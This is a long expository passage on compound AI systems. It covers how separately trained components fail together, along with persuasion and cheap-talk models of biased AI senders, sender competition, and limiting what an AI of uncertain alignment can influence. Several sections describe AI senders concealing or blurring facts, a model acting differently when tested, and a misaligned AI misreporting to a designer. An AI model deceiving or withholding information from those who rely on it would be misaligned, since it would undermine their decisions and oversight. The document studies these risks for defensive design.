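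Yang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the number of effective channels without knowing the right answers. They convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how many independent directions the lists span. This number, K*, is 1 if all the outputs point in the same direction and equals the number of outputs if they have nothing in common. Across their configurations, a higher K* generally went with higher accuracy, but K* measures how much the outputs differ, not whether the differences help. On a benchmark of school science questions, giving voting agents different personas raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while giving them different underlying models raised K* by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points.

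## Components with a shared goal that are trained separately

A nominator in a two-stage recommender can get stuck on a poor item even though every stage has the same objective. Failures like this don't require a conflict of interest. Economists began studying them in groups of people in the 1950s.

### Teams that get stuck

Economists call a group a team if its members share one objective but have different information. *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner, 1958) helped found the theory of teams. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) places the members on a directed acyclic graph, much like the components of a compound system. Each member chooses an action using only what it can observe, and the team tries to maximise a single function of all the actions.

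Suppose the exclusion applies in half of the claims, and the insurer's summariser always has the information to determine whether it does. The summariser can put a warning at the top of its paragraph, and the decider can act on warnings or ignore them. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| | Decider always pays | Decider refuses if there is a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser never warns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
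| Summariser warns if the exclusion applies | 0.5 | 1 |

If the system starts in the top left cell, neither component can improve it alone. Warnings don't help while the decider ignores them, and looking for warnings doesn't help while the summariser sends none. Changing both components would make every decision correct.

Changing one component alone also does no harm here, so random variation in training might eventually lead to the better pair. A small loss from each change can prevent this. Suppose writing warnings and checking for them each use extra tokens, which lowers the value by 0.01 per claim. Either change alone then lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.49, although both together would raise it to 0.98.

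Let V(v) be the value of a system with settings v = (v₁, …, v_K), and let v₋ₖ be the settings of every component except k. The settings are component-by-component optimal if, for every k and every alternative setting v′ₖ,

V(v) ≥ V(v′ₖ, v₋ₖ).

A joint optimum v* satisfies V(v*) ≥ V(v) for every v. Every joint optimum is component-by-component optimal, but the top left cell shows that the reverse is false. Team theorists call a component-by-component optimum "person-by-person optimal". *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes that such an optimum is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every player receives the team's payoff.

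Radner proved that the two kinds of optimum coincide in some teams. The version of his theorem in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) requires the team's cost to be convex and differentiable in the members' actions, along with some technical conditions. Under these conditions, the team is at its joint optimum if no member can improve the result with a small change. This can fail without differentiability. For example, if a system's quality is the smaller of two components' skill levels and both are zero, improving either one alone achieves nothing.

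Radner's theorem also applies only to static teams, in which no member's actions affect another member's information. Hand-offs don't meet this condition, because the summariser's choice of words determines what information the decider receives. Evstigneev and colleagues allow members to act one after another, but they assume that each member has all the information that the members before it on the graph had. This assumption fails when a summary drops an exclusion.

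### Perfect predictions and a bad decision

In many systems, one component forecasts some quantities and an optimiser then picks the best action as if the forecasts were certain. Developers usually train the forecaster to minimise squared error, in which case the best possible forecast is the average. In *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) compare this with end-to-end training, which adjusts the forecaster according to how well the final decision turns out. They assume that both methods learn perfectly, so any difference comes from what each method trains the forecaster to predict.

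Suppose a risky option pays X times Y, where X might be the number of units sold and Y the profit on each. The pair (X, Y) is either (2, 0) or (0, 2), with equal chance. A safe option pays 0.5. Each quantity averages 1, so two perfect forecasters report 1 and 1. The optimiser multiplies them, values the risky option at 1 and chooses it. It always receives 0. The error comes from the last term in

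E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, which measures how the two quantities vary together, is −1. The optimiser can't work this out from the two averages.

End-to-end training would find forecasts, such as 0 and 0, that lead the optimiser to the safe option. These forecasts raise the squared error for each quantity from 1 to 2, but they also raise the payoff from 0 to 0.5.

Cameron and colleagues measure the gap as the cost under separate training divided by the cost under end-to-end training. They bound the worst-case value of this ratio when there are d unknown quantities.

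| Problem | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Minimum-cost flow with two rounds of decisions | At least of order 2^d |
| Set cover with two rounds of decisions | At least of order √d · log(log d) / log d |
| Monotone submodular costs (each addition costs no less than zero, and less the more one already has) | At least of constant order |
| Costs that multiply two predictions | No limit as d grows |

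The first three bounds come from earlier work on the "price of correlation", the loss from treating related quantities as independent. The paper prints the constant in the third as e/(1 − e), which is negative and presumably a misprint for e/(e − 1), or about 1.6. The proof of the last bound uses pairs of quantities in which at least one is always zero, though both have positive averages. The option's true cost is therefore zero, but the optimiser calculates a positive cost and avoids the option. Repeating this in every dimension makes the unnecessary cost grow with d.

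The gap disappears if the objective is linear in the predicted quantities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the quantities are related. It also disappears for a product of two quantities if they are independent given the forecasters' input. For example, if rain raises both demand and travel times, giving both forecasters the weather report may be enough. A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the decision. If the safe option above were worth 1.5, the optimiser would choose it despite overvaluing the risky one.

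Cameron and colleagues also simulated a delivery company choosing one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers. The cost of a site depended on travel time multiplied by demand, and the two were correlated for half of the sites. Separate training did worse as the correlation became more positive, because it underestimated the cost of those sites. It had no disadvantage without correlation. Negative correlation made little difference because the errors rarely changed the choice of site.

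End-to-end training matched the best achievable result throughout, and so did a simpler method that estimated the average of each product directly from the data. A developer who knows that the optimiser needs the product can therefore close the gap by training a forecaster on that product, without end-to-end training. The evidence that this gap occurs in real systems is only indirect. Cameron and colleagues found published planning systems for buses, shared rides and car supply chains that multiply together predictions that probably share causes, but they lacked the raw data needed to measure the loss.

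### When a better component makes a worse system

A downstream component may have adapted to errors in its input. Suppose the retriever reports every booking date a day late, and the decider has learned to subtract a day. If an engineer corrects the retriever, the decider's dates will be a day early until somebody retrains it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a related problem in an image captioning system. Its language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the caption described a person instead. Better recognition of the bear wouldn't necessarily have improved the caption.

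*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies "self-defeating improvements", in which an upstream model gets better by its own measure but a downstream model gets worse, even after the developer retrains everything downstream.

To explain how this happens, they split the downstream model's excess loss into three parts. Let L(w∘v) be the expected loss when downstream model w uses the output of upstream model v. Let w* be the best possible model for the downstream task, w† the best one that uses v's output, and w†_H the best of the type that the developer is training, such as a linear model. Then

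L(w∘v) − L(w*) = [L(w†∘v) − L(w*)] + [L(w†_H∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w†_H∘v)].

The first bracket is the upstream error, which would remain even if v's output were used in the best possible way. It can grow when the two models' measures differ. An image model that separates cats from dogs may improve by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which makes the representation useless for telling breeds apart. The second bracket is the approximation error. It grows if the new output is more accurate but using it requires a more complicated rule than the downstream model can represent. The third is the estimation error, which grows if the downstream model can represent the right rule but needs more training examples to learn it.

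When a system has two upstream models, improving one can also remove a useful difference between them. Suppose that of 100 claims, the insurer should pay 60, refuse 30 because of strikes, and refuse 10 because the policy has lapsed. Checker A misses all the strikes and is right on 70 claims. Checker B misses all the lapsed policies and is right on 90. A decider that refuses every claim that either checker flags is right on all 100. An engineer then replaces A with a version that catches the strikes but misses the lapsed policies. A's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the system's falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the decider can't help, because both checkers now give the same output for the lapsed policies as for the 60 valid claims.

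Wu, Guo and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the two images, and the system calculates depth from it. They replaced a version of this model trained on depth errors with one trained on disparity errors, which lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two kinds of detector, which had the following average precision in three dimensions (higher is better).

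| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby ones | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby ones | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that. Most cars were far away, so the car detectors lost information they needed. The pedestrian test covered only the first 20 metres, where the new estimates were better, yet one pedestrian detector lost almost seven points, probably because its training data included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. Training only on nearby pedestrians reversed the effect, but for Point-RCNN this only brought the score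 with the new disparity model back to about that of the original system.

### Learning what each output is worth to the system

End-to-end training normally traces the final error back through every component, which requires each step to be differentiable. Prompts, search tools and choices between models are not differentiable, so the *OPTIMAS* method of Wu, Sarthi and colleagues instead gives each component a local reward function, which scores its output by how much that output is likely to help the whole system.

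1. Run the system up to component k and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the system from each output and compare the average final scores. Label the output with the higher average as preferred.
3. Train the local reward function rₖ on many such pairs by minimising −log σ(rₖ(preferred) − rₖ(other)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.
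4. Pick a component at random and improve it against its local reward. For a prompt, this means ranking several rewrites. For a model's weights, it means reinforcement learning.
5. Keep the change only if the whole system does better on 20 validation cases.
6. After a change, collect a few new pairs and update the local rewards, because the same output may now be worth more or less to the altered system.

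Step 2 is essential because an output's usefulness downstream is hard to judge by inspection. Given 20 examples as a guide, GPT-4o picked the more useful of two intermediate outputs 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The local rewards were right 78% of the time.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested the method on five systems built with small or older models. For each system, the table compares the method with the best-scoring alternative, counting an unchanged system as one of the alternatives.

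| Task | Test cases | Before | Best alternative | *OPTIMAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 99 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 70 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The reported average gain is 11.9%, but two of the tasks use a weaker baseline than the best one available. Using the best baseline for both lowers the average to about 10.6%. Most of the test sets are small. The gain in product recommendation amounts to two or three more correct predictions out of 99.

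The method used an average of 710 runs of the whole system, compared with about 800 for each of two rival prompt optimisers, TextGrad and DSPy. This saving is uncertain because Wu, Sarthi and colleagues seem to have counted the preference pairs for only one of the three components in product recommendation. They report 313 runs for that task, but including all three components, at two runs per pair, would bring the total to about 750, compared with 320 for TextGrad and 240 for DSPy. Retraining two of the models also took about six GPU-hours.

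The convergence theorem for *OPTIMAS* guarantees only a component-by-component optimum. In the insurer's example with token costs, a system that starts with no warnings and a decider that always pays would stay that way, because the method tries each change alone and step 5 rejects it. The local rewards also reproduce any faults in the final measure. In the question-answering system, they became biased towards short answers because the scoring formula penalises extra words.

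### Adapting the judge to the pipeline

In *PARM*, Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026) retrain the models that choose between the components' outputs and leave the components unchanged. Their system solves word problems on topics such as scheduling and logistics in two stages. One language model turns the problem into a mathematical formulation, and another writes a Python program to solve it. Each stage uses Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores 32 candidates.

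An ordinary reward model may give a high score to a formulation that is correct but too complicated for the second stage to turn into working code. To create better training data, Fan and colleagues generate several formulations for each problem and several programs for each formulation, then run all the programs. A program counts as good if it passes the check, and a formulation counts as good if at least one of its programs passes. They then train one reward model for each stage on pairs of good and bad candidates, with no human labelling.

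If one formulation leads to a working program in 31 cases out of 32 and another in only one, the "at least one" rule counts both as good, although the first is a far safer choice for the next stage. *OPTIMAS* compares averages, so it would distinguish between them if it sampled enough continuations.

The next table shows the share of problems solved, with models from the Qwen series and a reward model called Skywork.

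| Benchmark | Problems | One candidate per stage | Ordinary reward model | Adapted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 100 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| NLP4LP | 65 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

This corresponds to about 56, 65 and 73 of the 284 problems, so roughly half of the improvement comes from having a reward model at all and half from adapting it. The advantage shrank when the second model could read the error messages and try again. On NL4Opt, a system with this ability and no reward model solved 53%, and no system with a reward model solved more. On a separate test of 1,319 school-level maths problems, adapted reward models raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.3%, but Fan and colleagues didn't test unadapted ones there.

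The main drawback is the amount of training data required. For the school-level problems, ten plans for each of 7,473 problems and ten programs for each plan came to almost 750,000 programs. A third stage with ten candidates would multiply that by ten. Early stages would also have fewer good examples to learn from, because success would depend on every later stage. Fan and colleagues tested only two stages, and their method works only when a program can check the final result.

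### Why developers still train components separately

Developers often have no choice but to train components separately. Wu, Guo and colleagues point out that a cloud provider may own the upstream model, or the models' training data may sit in different data centres. Developers may update a personalisation model every few hours, but they can't retrain a large language model that often. An upstream model may also supply thousands of downstream ones, and to train them jointly, somebody would have to decide how much weight each one gets. If their needs conflict, joint training can't satisfy them all.

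Separate training also keeps a component useful for more than one purpose. In the example with X and Y, end-to-end training might lead the forecasters to report 0 and 0. Suppose the firm adds an option that pays X alone. This option is worth 1 on average, but an optimiser that relies on the forecast of 0 would take the safe 0.5 instead. With the honest forecast of 1, it would choose the new option.

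In the same example, an engineer can check an honest forecast against sales records without running the rest of the system, and an auditor can do so without access to the optimiser. A forecast of 0 would fail this check even though the system as a whole works well, so a failed check would no longer indicate a fault. If the system later made bad decisions, it would be harder to tell which component was responsible. Joint training may even remove the hand-off, if a prompt optimiser produces prompts that make the downstream component do the upstream one's work.

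A component is also easier to replace if its output has a fixed meaning. Suppose two components develop a private convention in which a warning means "pay". They would make perfect decisions together, but replacing the summariser with one that used warnings in the ordinary sense would make every decision wrong. Wu, Guo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting tighter limits on what a model may output, for example by calibrating its probabilities so that events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. Such limits would make replacements more predictable, but they wouldn't fix a forecast of the wrong quantity, since both averages in the example are already exact.

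A developer can keep the components separate and still remove much of the loss by changing what the upstream one predicts. A third forecaster trained on the product XY would report 0, which anyone can check against the records and which leads to the right decision. To choose such a target, the developer has to know how the downstream component will use the forecast, and that use may change when the downstream stage is an auction whose bidders respond to the information they receive. The developer also has to test replacements in the complete system, because checker A's improvement from 70% to 90% would have passed any test of the checker alone.

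## Upstream components that want a different decision

The retriever, the summariser and the decider all serve the insurer, but the customer's AI assistant comes from a vendor that built it to get claims paid. The assistant is a sender whose goal differs from that of the receiver, the decider that reads its documents. How much the receiver can learn depends on whether the sender commits to a reporting rule before seeing the facts or chooses its message afterwards.

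### A sender that commits to a reporting rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) analyses senders that commit in advance. In its best-known example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the payoffs. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and has to report the result. The judge knows how reliable the investigation is.

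With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty and is always right. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation somewhere in between. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If the judge convicts when the odds are even, 60 defendants are convicted and 40 are acquitted. The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 acquitted ones, or 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation.

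None of the reports was false, and the judge interpreted each one correctly. She can always ignore a report, so by Blackwell's theorem the investigation can't leave her worse off than having no report. But the prosecutor can design it so that she is no better off either. Only 30 defendants are guilty, and the judge follows the reports only if at least half of the people she convicts are guilty, so the prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions.

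Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, restate the general solution. Let μ be the receiver's belief after the message, μ₀ the belief before it, and v(μ) the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on μ. A committed sender in effect chooses a distribution of beliefs to

maximise E[v(μ)] subject to E[μ] = μ₀.

The constraint holds because a receiver who follows Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. In the courtroom, v is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The prosecutor induces a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a belief of 0 with probability 0.4, which average to the prior of 0.3. On a graph of v, this corresponds to drawing a straight line from the origin to the point where v jumps to 1 and reading its height at 0.3.

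The receiver's gain disappears in the same way whenever it has two options and the sender always wants the one that the receiver would reject without further information. The sender can recommend that option more often as long as the receiver still benefits on average from following the recommendation, so it does best to continue until the benefit is gone. Another example in Li and colleagues' paper is a professor who wants every student hired, although only a third are strong. An employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor does best to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. The employer then hires two thirds of the students and gains nothing on average.

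### A sender that can say anything

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied senders without such a commitment in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call these senders' messages "cheap talk" because they don't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

Suppose that a traveller's loss is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The assistant has the exact figure, and the insurer wants to pay exactly that amount. The vendor designed the assistant to aim for a payment £100 higher. Let θ be the loss, a the payment and b = 0.1 the bias, all in thousands of pounds. The insurer's objective is to minimise (a − θ)², and the assistant's is to minimise (a − θ − b)².

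An exact figure isn't credible. If the insurer believed it, the assistant would add £100. If the insurer subtracted £100 to compensate, the assistant would add £200, and so on. A vaguer message can be credible, such as one that reports only whether the loss is below or above £300. The insurer then pays the average loss in the reported range, £150 or £650. For a customer who lost exactly £300, the assistant aims for £400, which is £250 away from both payments. For any smaller loss it prefers the £150 payment, and for any larger loss the £650 payment, so it has no reason to lie.

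More detail would require more ranges. At every boundary between two ranges, the assistant has to be indifferent between the two payments, which makes each range 4b, or £400, longer than the one below it. Ranges of £300 and £700 meet this condition. Three ranges would take up more than £1,200, so two is the maximum. With a bias of £250 or more, even two ranges don't fit, so the assistant can't convey anything. Whatever the bias, it is also possible that the messages convey nothing, because if the insurer ignores every message, the assistant gains nothing from making them informative.

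A range of length L adds L³/12 to the insurer's average squared error.

| What the insurer learns | Average squared error | Square root, in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 289 |
| Below or above £300 | 0.031 | 176 |
| The exact loss | 0 | 0 |

The two messages remove 63% of the error. The vagueness also raises the assistant's average loss, which is always the insurer's plus b², or 0.041 with two messages and 0.01 with full disclosure. The assistant would therefore gain from committing to tell the truth, if it could. Commitment would lead to full disclosure here, although the prosecutor used it to ensure that the judge gained nothing. Whether the sender's commitment helps the receiver depends on how their aims differ.

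Suppose the assistant's message now goes to a triage program, which reports to the decider, and the triage vendor also wants higher payments. The program receives only the range the loss is in. If the message is "below £300", the expected loss is £150. With a bias of £200, the program's preferred payment is £350, which is closer to £150 than to £650, so it passes the message on honestly and the second bias does no further harm. With a bias above £250, it would always report "above £300", and the decider would learn nothing and pay £500 every time. If the program with the £200 bias had instead known the exact loss and reported it directly, it could have distinguished only losses below £100 from the rest. Biases along a chain therefore don't simply add up. A coarse message can pass through several biased components intact, but it conveys nothing once a component's bias is too large.

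### Which model fits a deployed component

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues argue that commitment describes current models fairly well, because a firm trains a model at considerable expense and then deploys it with fixed weights and little memory between sessions. They expect cheap talk to become more relevant as agents retain more state and change their behaviour over time.

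Fixed weights alone don't make a commitment, because the receiver also has to know the rule. The judge knew that three in seven innocent defendants would get an incriminating result. The insurer could estimate the corresponding figure by running the assistant on old claims and counting how often it leaves out an endorsement that matters. The estimate loses its value if the vendor can rewrite the assistant's prompt overnight, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A model with fixed weights can also adapt when its context includes the insurer's past decisions, in which case cheap talk describes the situation better.

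Li and colleagues create commitment between two language models by copying into the receiver's prompt the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages. A contract that requires a vendor to disclose its prompt and freeze the model version would have a similar effect. This would help both sides in the claims example, but only the prosecutor in the courtroom.

### Receivers that misjudge the evidence

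The judge at least does no worse than she would with no information, provided she follows Bayes' rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested how closely language models follow it. They split historical trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, into pieces of evidence and had models play the court. Without special instructions, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, while smaller ones formed noisier beliefs.

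They also had the models imitate known human biases. One of the formulas, from the economist David Grether, can be written for two states as

odds after the evidence = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. The judge pays too little attention to how common guilt is in general if α is below 1, and too much if α is above 1.

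The table applies the formula to the prosecutor's problem, assuming β = 1 and a prosecutor who knows the judge's type and redesigns the investigation accordingly. Without information, all four judges would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

| Judge | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 60% | 70% |
| Underweights the prior (α = 0.5) | 76% | 54% |
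| Overweights the prior (α = 2) | 43% | 87% |
| Follows Bayes' rule but convicts only at 90% certainty | 33% | 97% |

The judge who underweights the prior would do better to ignore the prosecutor's evidence, but the one who overweights it does better than the Bayesian judge, because the prosecutor has to supply stronger evidence to get a conviction. Overweighting the prior isn't better in general. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem by de Clippel and Zhang that, within a broad class of distortions, no two updating rules can be ranked across all persuasion problems.

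The last row suggests a remedy, which is for the judge to announce a demanding standard before the prosecutor designs the investigation, and to keep to it even when the evidence makes guilt 60% likely. A human judge might find it hard to keep to the standard, but a developer can write the threshold into the decider's code. This threshold resembles the one that Kleinberg and Kleinberg set for an agent's proposals, and it can fail in a similar way. If no available investigation can reach 90% certainty, the judge acquits everyone and is again right only 70% of the time.

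### Experiments with language models as senders

Cheng and You had language models argue for a claim, taken from online debates and similar sources, to a receiver played by another model. The receiver gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's gain was how far that position moved in the sender's favour. After a single message, the best of seven senders, DeepSeek-R1, moved a Llama 3.1 receiver by only 0.23 points on average. After three rounds it moved the receiver by 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. All of these are now old models.

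They also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against the Llama 3.1 receiver, with the gain as its reward. The table shows average gains after three rounds.

| Sender | Llama 3.1 8B as receiver | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.81 |

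Training also improved the sender's results with receivers not used in training. But the choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. The untrained 3B model shifted Mistral's decisions more than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama's. An engineer worried about a persuasive upstream component may therefore learn more from testing several receivers than from comparing senders.

The experiment is only loosely connected to the theory it draws on. On average, a Bayesian receiver's beliefs don't shift in either direction. A conviction rate can still jump from 0 to 60%, because the verdict changes abruptly at a threshold, but a position on a seven-point scale probably follows belief more smoothly. An average shift of more than a point in the sender's favour therefore suggests that the receivers gave one-sided arguments too much weight. In a check, 45 people mostly found the receiver's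 reactions reasonable in direction and size, but they judged individual conversations, where a consistent drift is hard to see. Because the debates concern opinions, the experiment also can't show whether the receivers made worse decisions.

Li and colleagues stay closer to the theory. Both players are language models, and the method searches for the best prompt for each one. In every round, a model proposes a better prompt for each player given what the other is doing, and a program estimates the payoffs and recalculates the equilibrium. The search stops when it finds no better prompt for either player. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the known solutions for the courtroom, the recommendation letters and a problem about where to send traffic police.

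Li and colleagues found that models with ordinary alignment training were poor at hiding or blurring relevant facts. To speed up the search, they had another model rate how much each message concealed, and the sender revised its message in response. An ordinary summariser is therefore unlikely to arrive at the prosecutor's strategy by itself. But a vendor that repeatedly tunes an assistant to raise the share of claims paid could produce that strategy without ever telling the assistant to hide anything.

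The 2026 study of Old Bailey trials also found that a sender learns more from training against varied receivers. Small models trained against several kinds of biased receiver changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian receivers, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. But in all three studies, the sender's only task was persuasion. None placed a biased sub-agent under a coordinator with a job to finish, so they don't show how often sub-agents in working systems withhold information.

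### Competition among senders

A receiver that can't find an unbiased sender may be able to consult several with different biases. Collina and colleagues examine when this is as good as having one sender that shares the receiver's aims. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in state y, and U_i(a, y) the utility of sender i. The senders satisfy "approximate market alignment" if there are non-negative weights w_i that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

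|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the senders' preferences has to be close to the user's, even if no single sender's preferences are. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model prefers good treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every drug's maker sponsors a model, the biases toward particular drugs cancel out in the average.

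Their first theorem concerns senders that commit to their rules at the same time, each taking the others' rules into account. It assumes that any one sender could lead the user to the best action that the senders' combined information allows. In every Nash equilibrium, the user then gets at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned sender.

1. Start from an equilibrium and let one sender switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned sender would use. The user now gets at least U*.
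2. The result is the same whichever sender switches, because the user takes the best action no matter who led her to it.
3. In equilibrium no sender gains by switching, so each of them likes the equilibrium at least as much as this result.
4. The weighted average of the senders therefore likes it at least as much too. That average is within ε of the user's utility on both sides of the comparison, so the user loses at most 2ε.

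Another theorem gives the same guarantee without requiring the user to know the weights. She tests all the senders and then uses only the best one, as a firm might when it picks a vendor. This version doesn't require that a sender could lead her to the best possible action, but it assumes that the senders who lose the contract still care what she decides, as a drug company does and a vendor that only wants its fee may not.

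A counterexample by Collina and colleagues shows that the result requires competition. In it, two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 when an innocent defendant goes free, 1 when a guilty one does and 0 for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so ε is zero.

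Suppose each lawyer prepares a case as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor provides no information, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict. The defence reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The defendants reported as innocent are then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits them. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone, so she gains nothing from having two experts with opposite biases. If the prosecutor took the defence's rule into account, he would expose the guilty defendants that the defence reports as innocent, and his payoff would double from 2/3 to 4/3.

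An engineer who merges the outputs of two vendors' models may well be in this position. The models differ, but neither vendor designed its product with the other in mind. The theorem would help the engineer only if the vendors knew about each other and could respond, for example by seeing and challenging each other's submissions.

The condition also fails if all the senders are biased in the same direction. Every customer's assistant has an objective that favors paying the claim, so every weighted average of those objectives does too, and adding more of these assistants doesn't reduce ε. The insurer would need a sender with the opposite interest, such as a model run by a reinsurer that bears part of the cost of overpayments.

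Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment could also arise by accident, if developers all aim at the user's utility and miss in random directions. They prove that the simple average of k independent models satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − δ if

k > [ln(2 × number of actions × number of states) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 254 models, and the user could still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real models also share training data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

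A further theorem covers users who learn only roughly what each action is worth. It requires the user to report her beliefs honestly in every round of conversation. Its bound on the number of rounds is impractically large, at about 60 trillion to guarantee estimates within 0.1 for two actions with 90% probability. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments mostly test whether a good weighted average exists. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios using a prompt that represented the user. It then rated them again using 100 rewordings of that prompt, which represented imperfect models. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single model. Weighted averages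 of nine language models also came closer to individual people's survey answers than any single model did.

These results are encouraging but don't establish the theorem's condition, which must hold for every action and state. As with the reward models in Best-of-N sampling, a low average error can hide large errors in rare cases, which a sender can exploit. Rewordings of one prompt are also a weak substitute for firms with rival interests.

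Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games in which the user picks the best of up to six senders. Her utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equalled that minimum. Going from one sender to two usually improved it greatly. They acknowledge that the theory requires senders to find equilibria that are hard to compute and the user to draw correct conclusions from everything she hears.

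### Limiting what an AI of unknown alignment can influence

Sometimes the receiver has only one sender and doesn't know whether it shares her aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much information a designer should give such an AI. The designer has to decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment. She can give the AI another attribute of each patient, which may or may not be related to that need, and the AI reports how the two are related.

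Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The designer treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. The report is consistent with the overall share of patients the designer knows need treatment, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. She treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, and gets −0.6.

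A designer who checks the AI's report against known averages therefore wouldn't detect the lie, but she can control how many patients a lie could affect. If the attribute separates slightly less than 20% of patients from the rest, the AI can't persuade her to treat the larger group, because even if that group included every patient who needs treatment, they would make up less than half of it.

The table shows which option is best on average, if an aligned AI brings about the best case and a misaligned one the worst.

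| Patients the attribute separates | Best case | Worst case | Best option if the probability of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

Moving from none to 20% adds as much to the possible loss as to the possible gain. Moving from 20% to 40% adds twice as much to the loss, because the AI can now choose which group to misrepresent.

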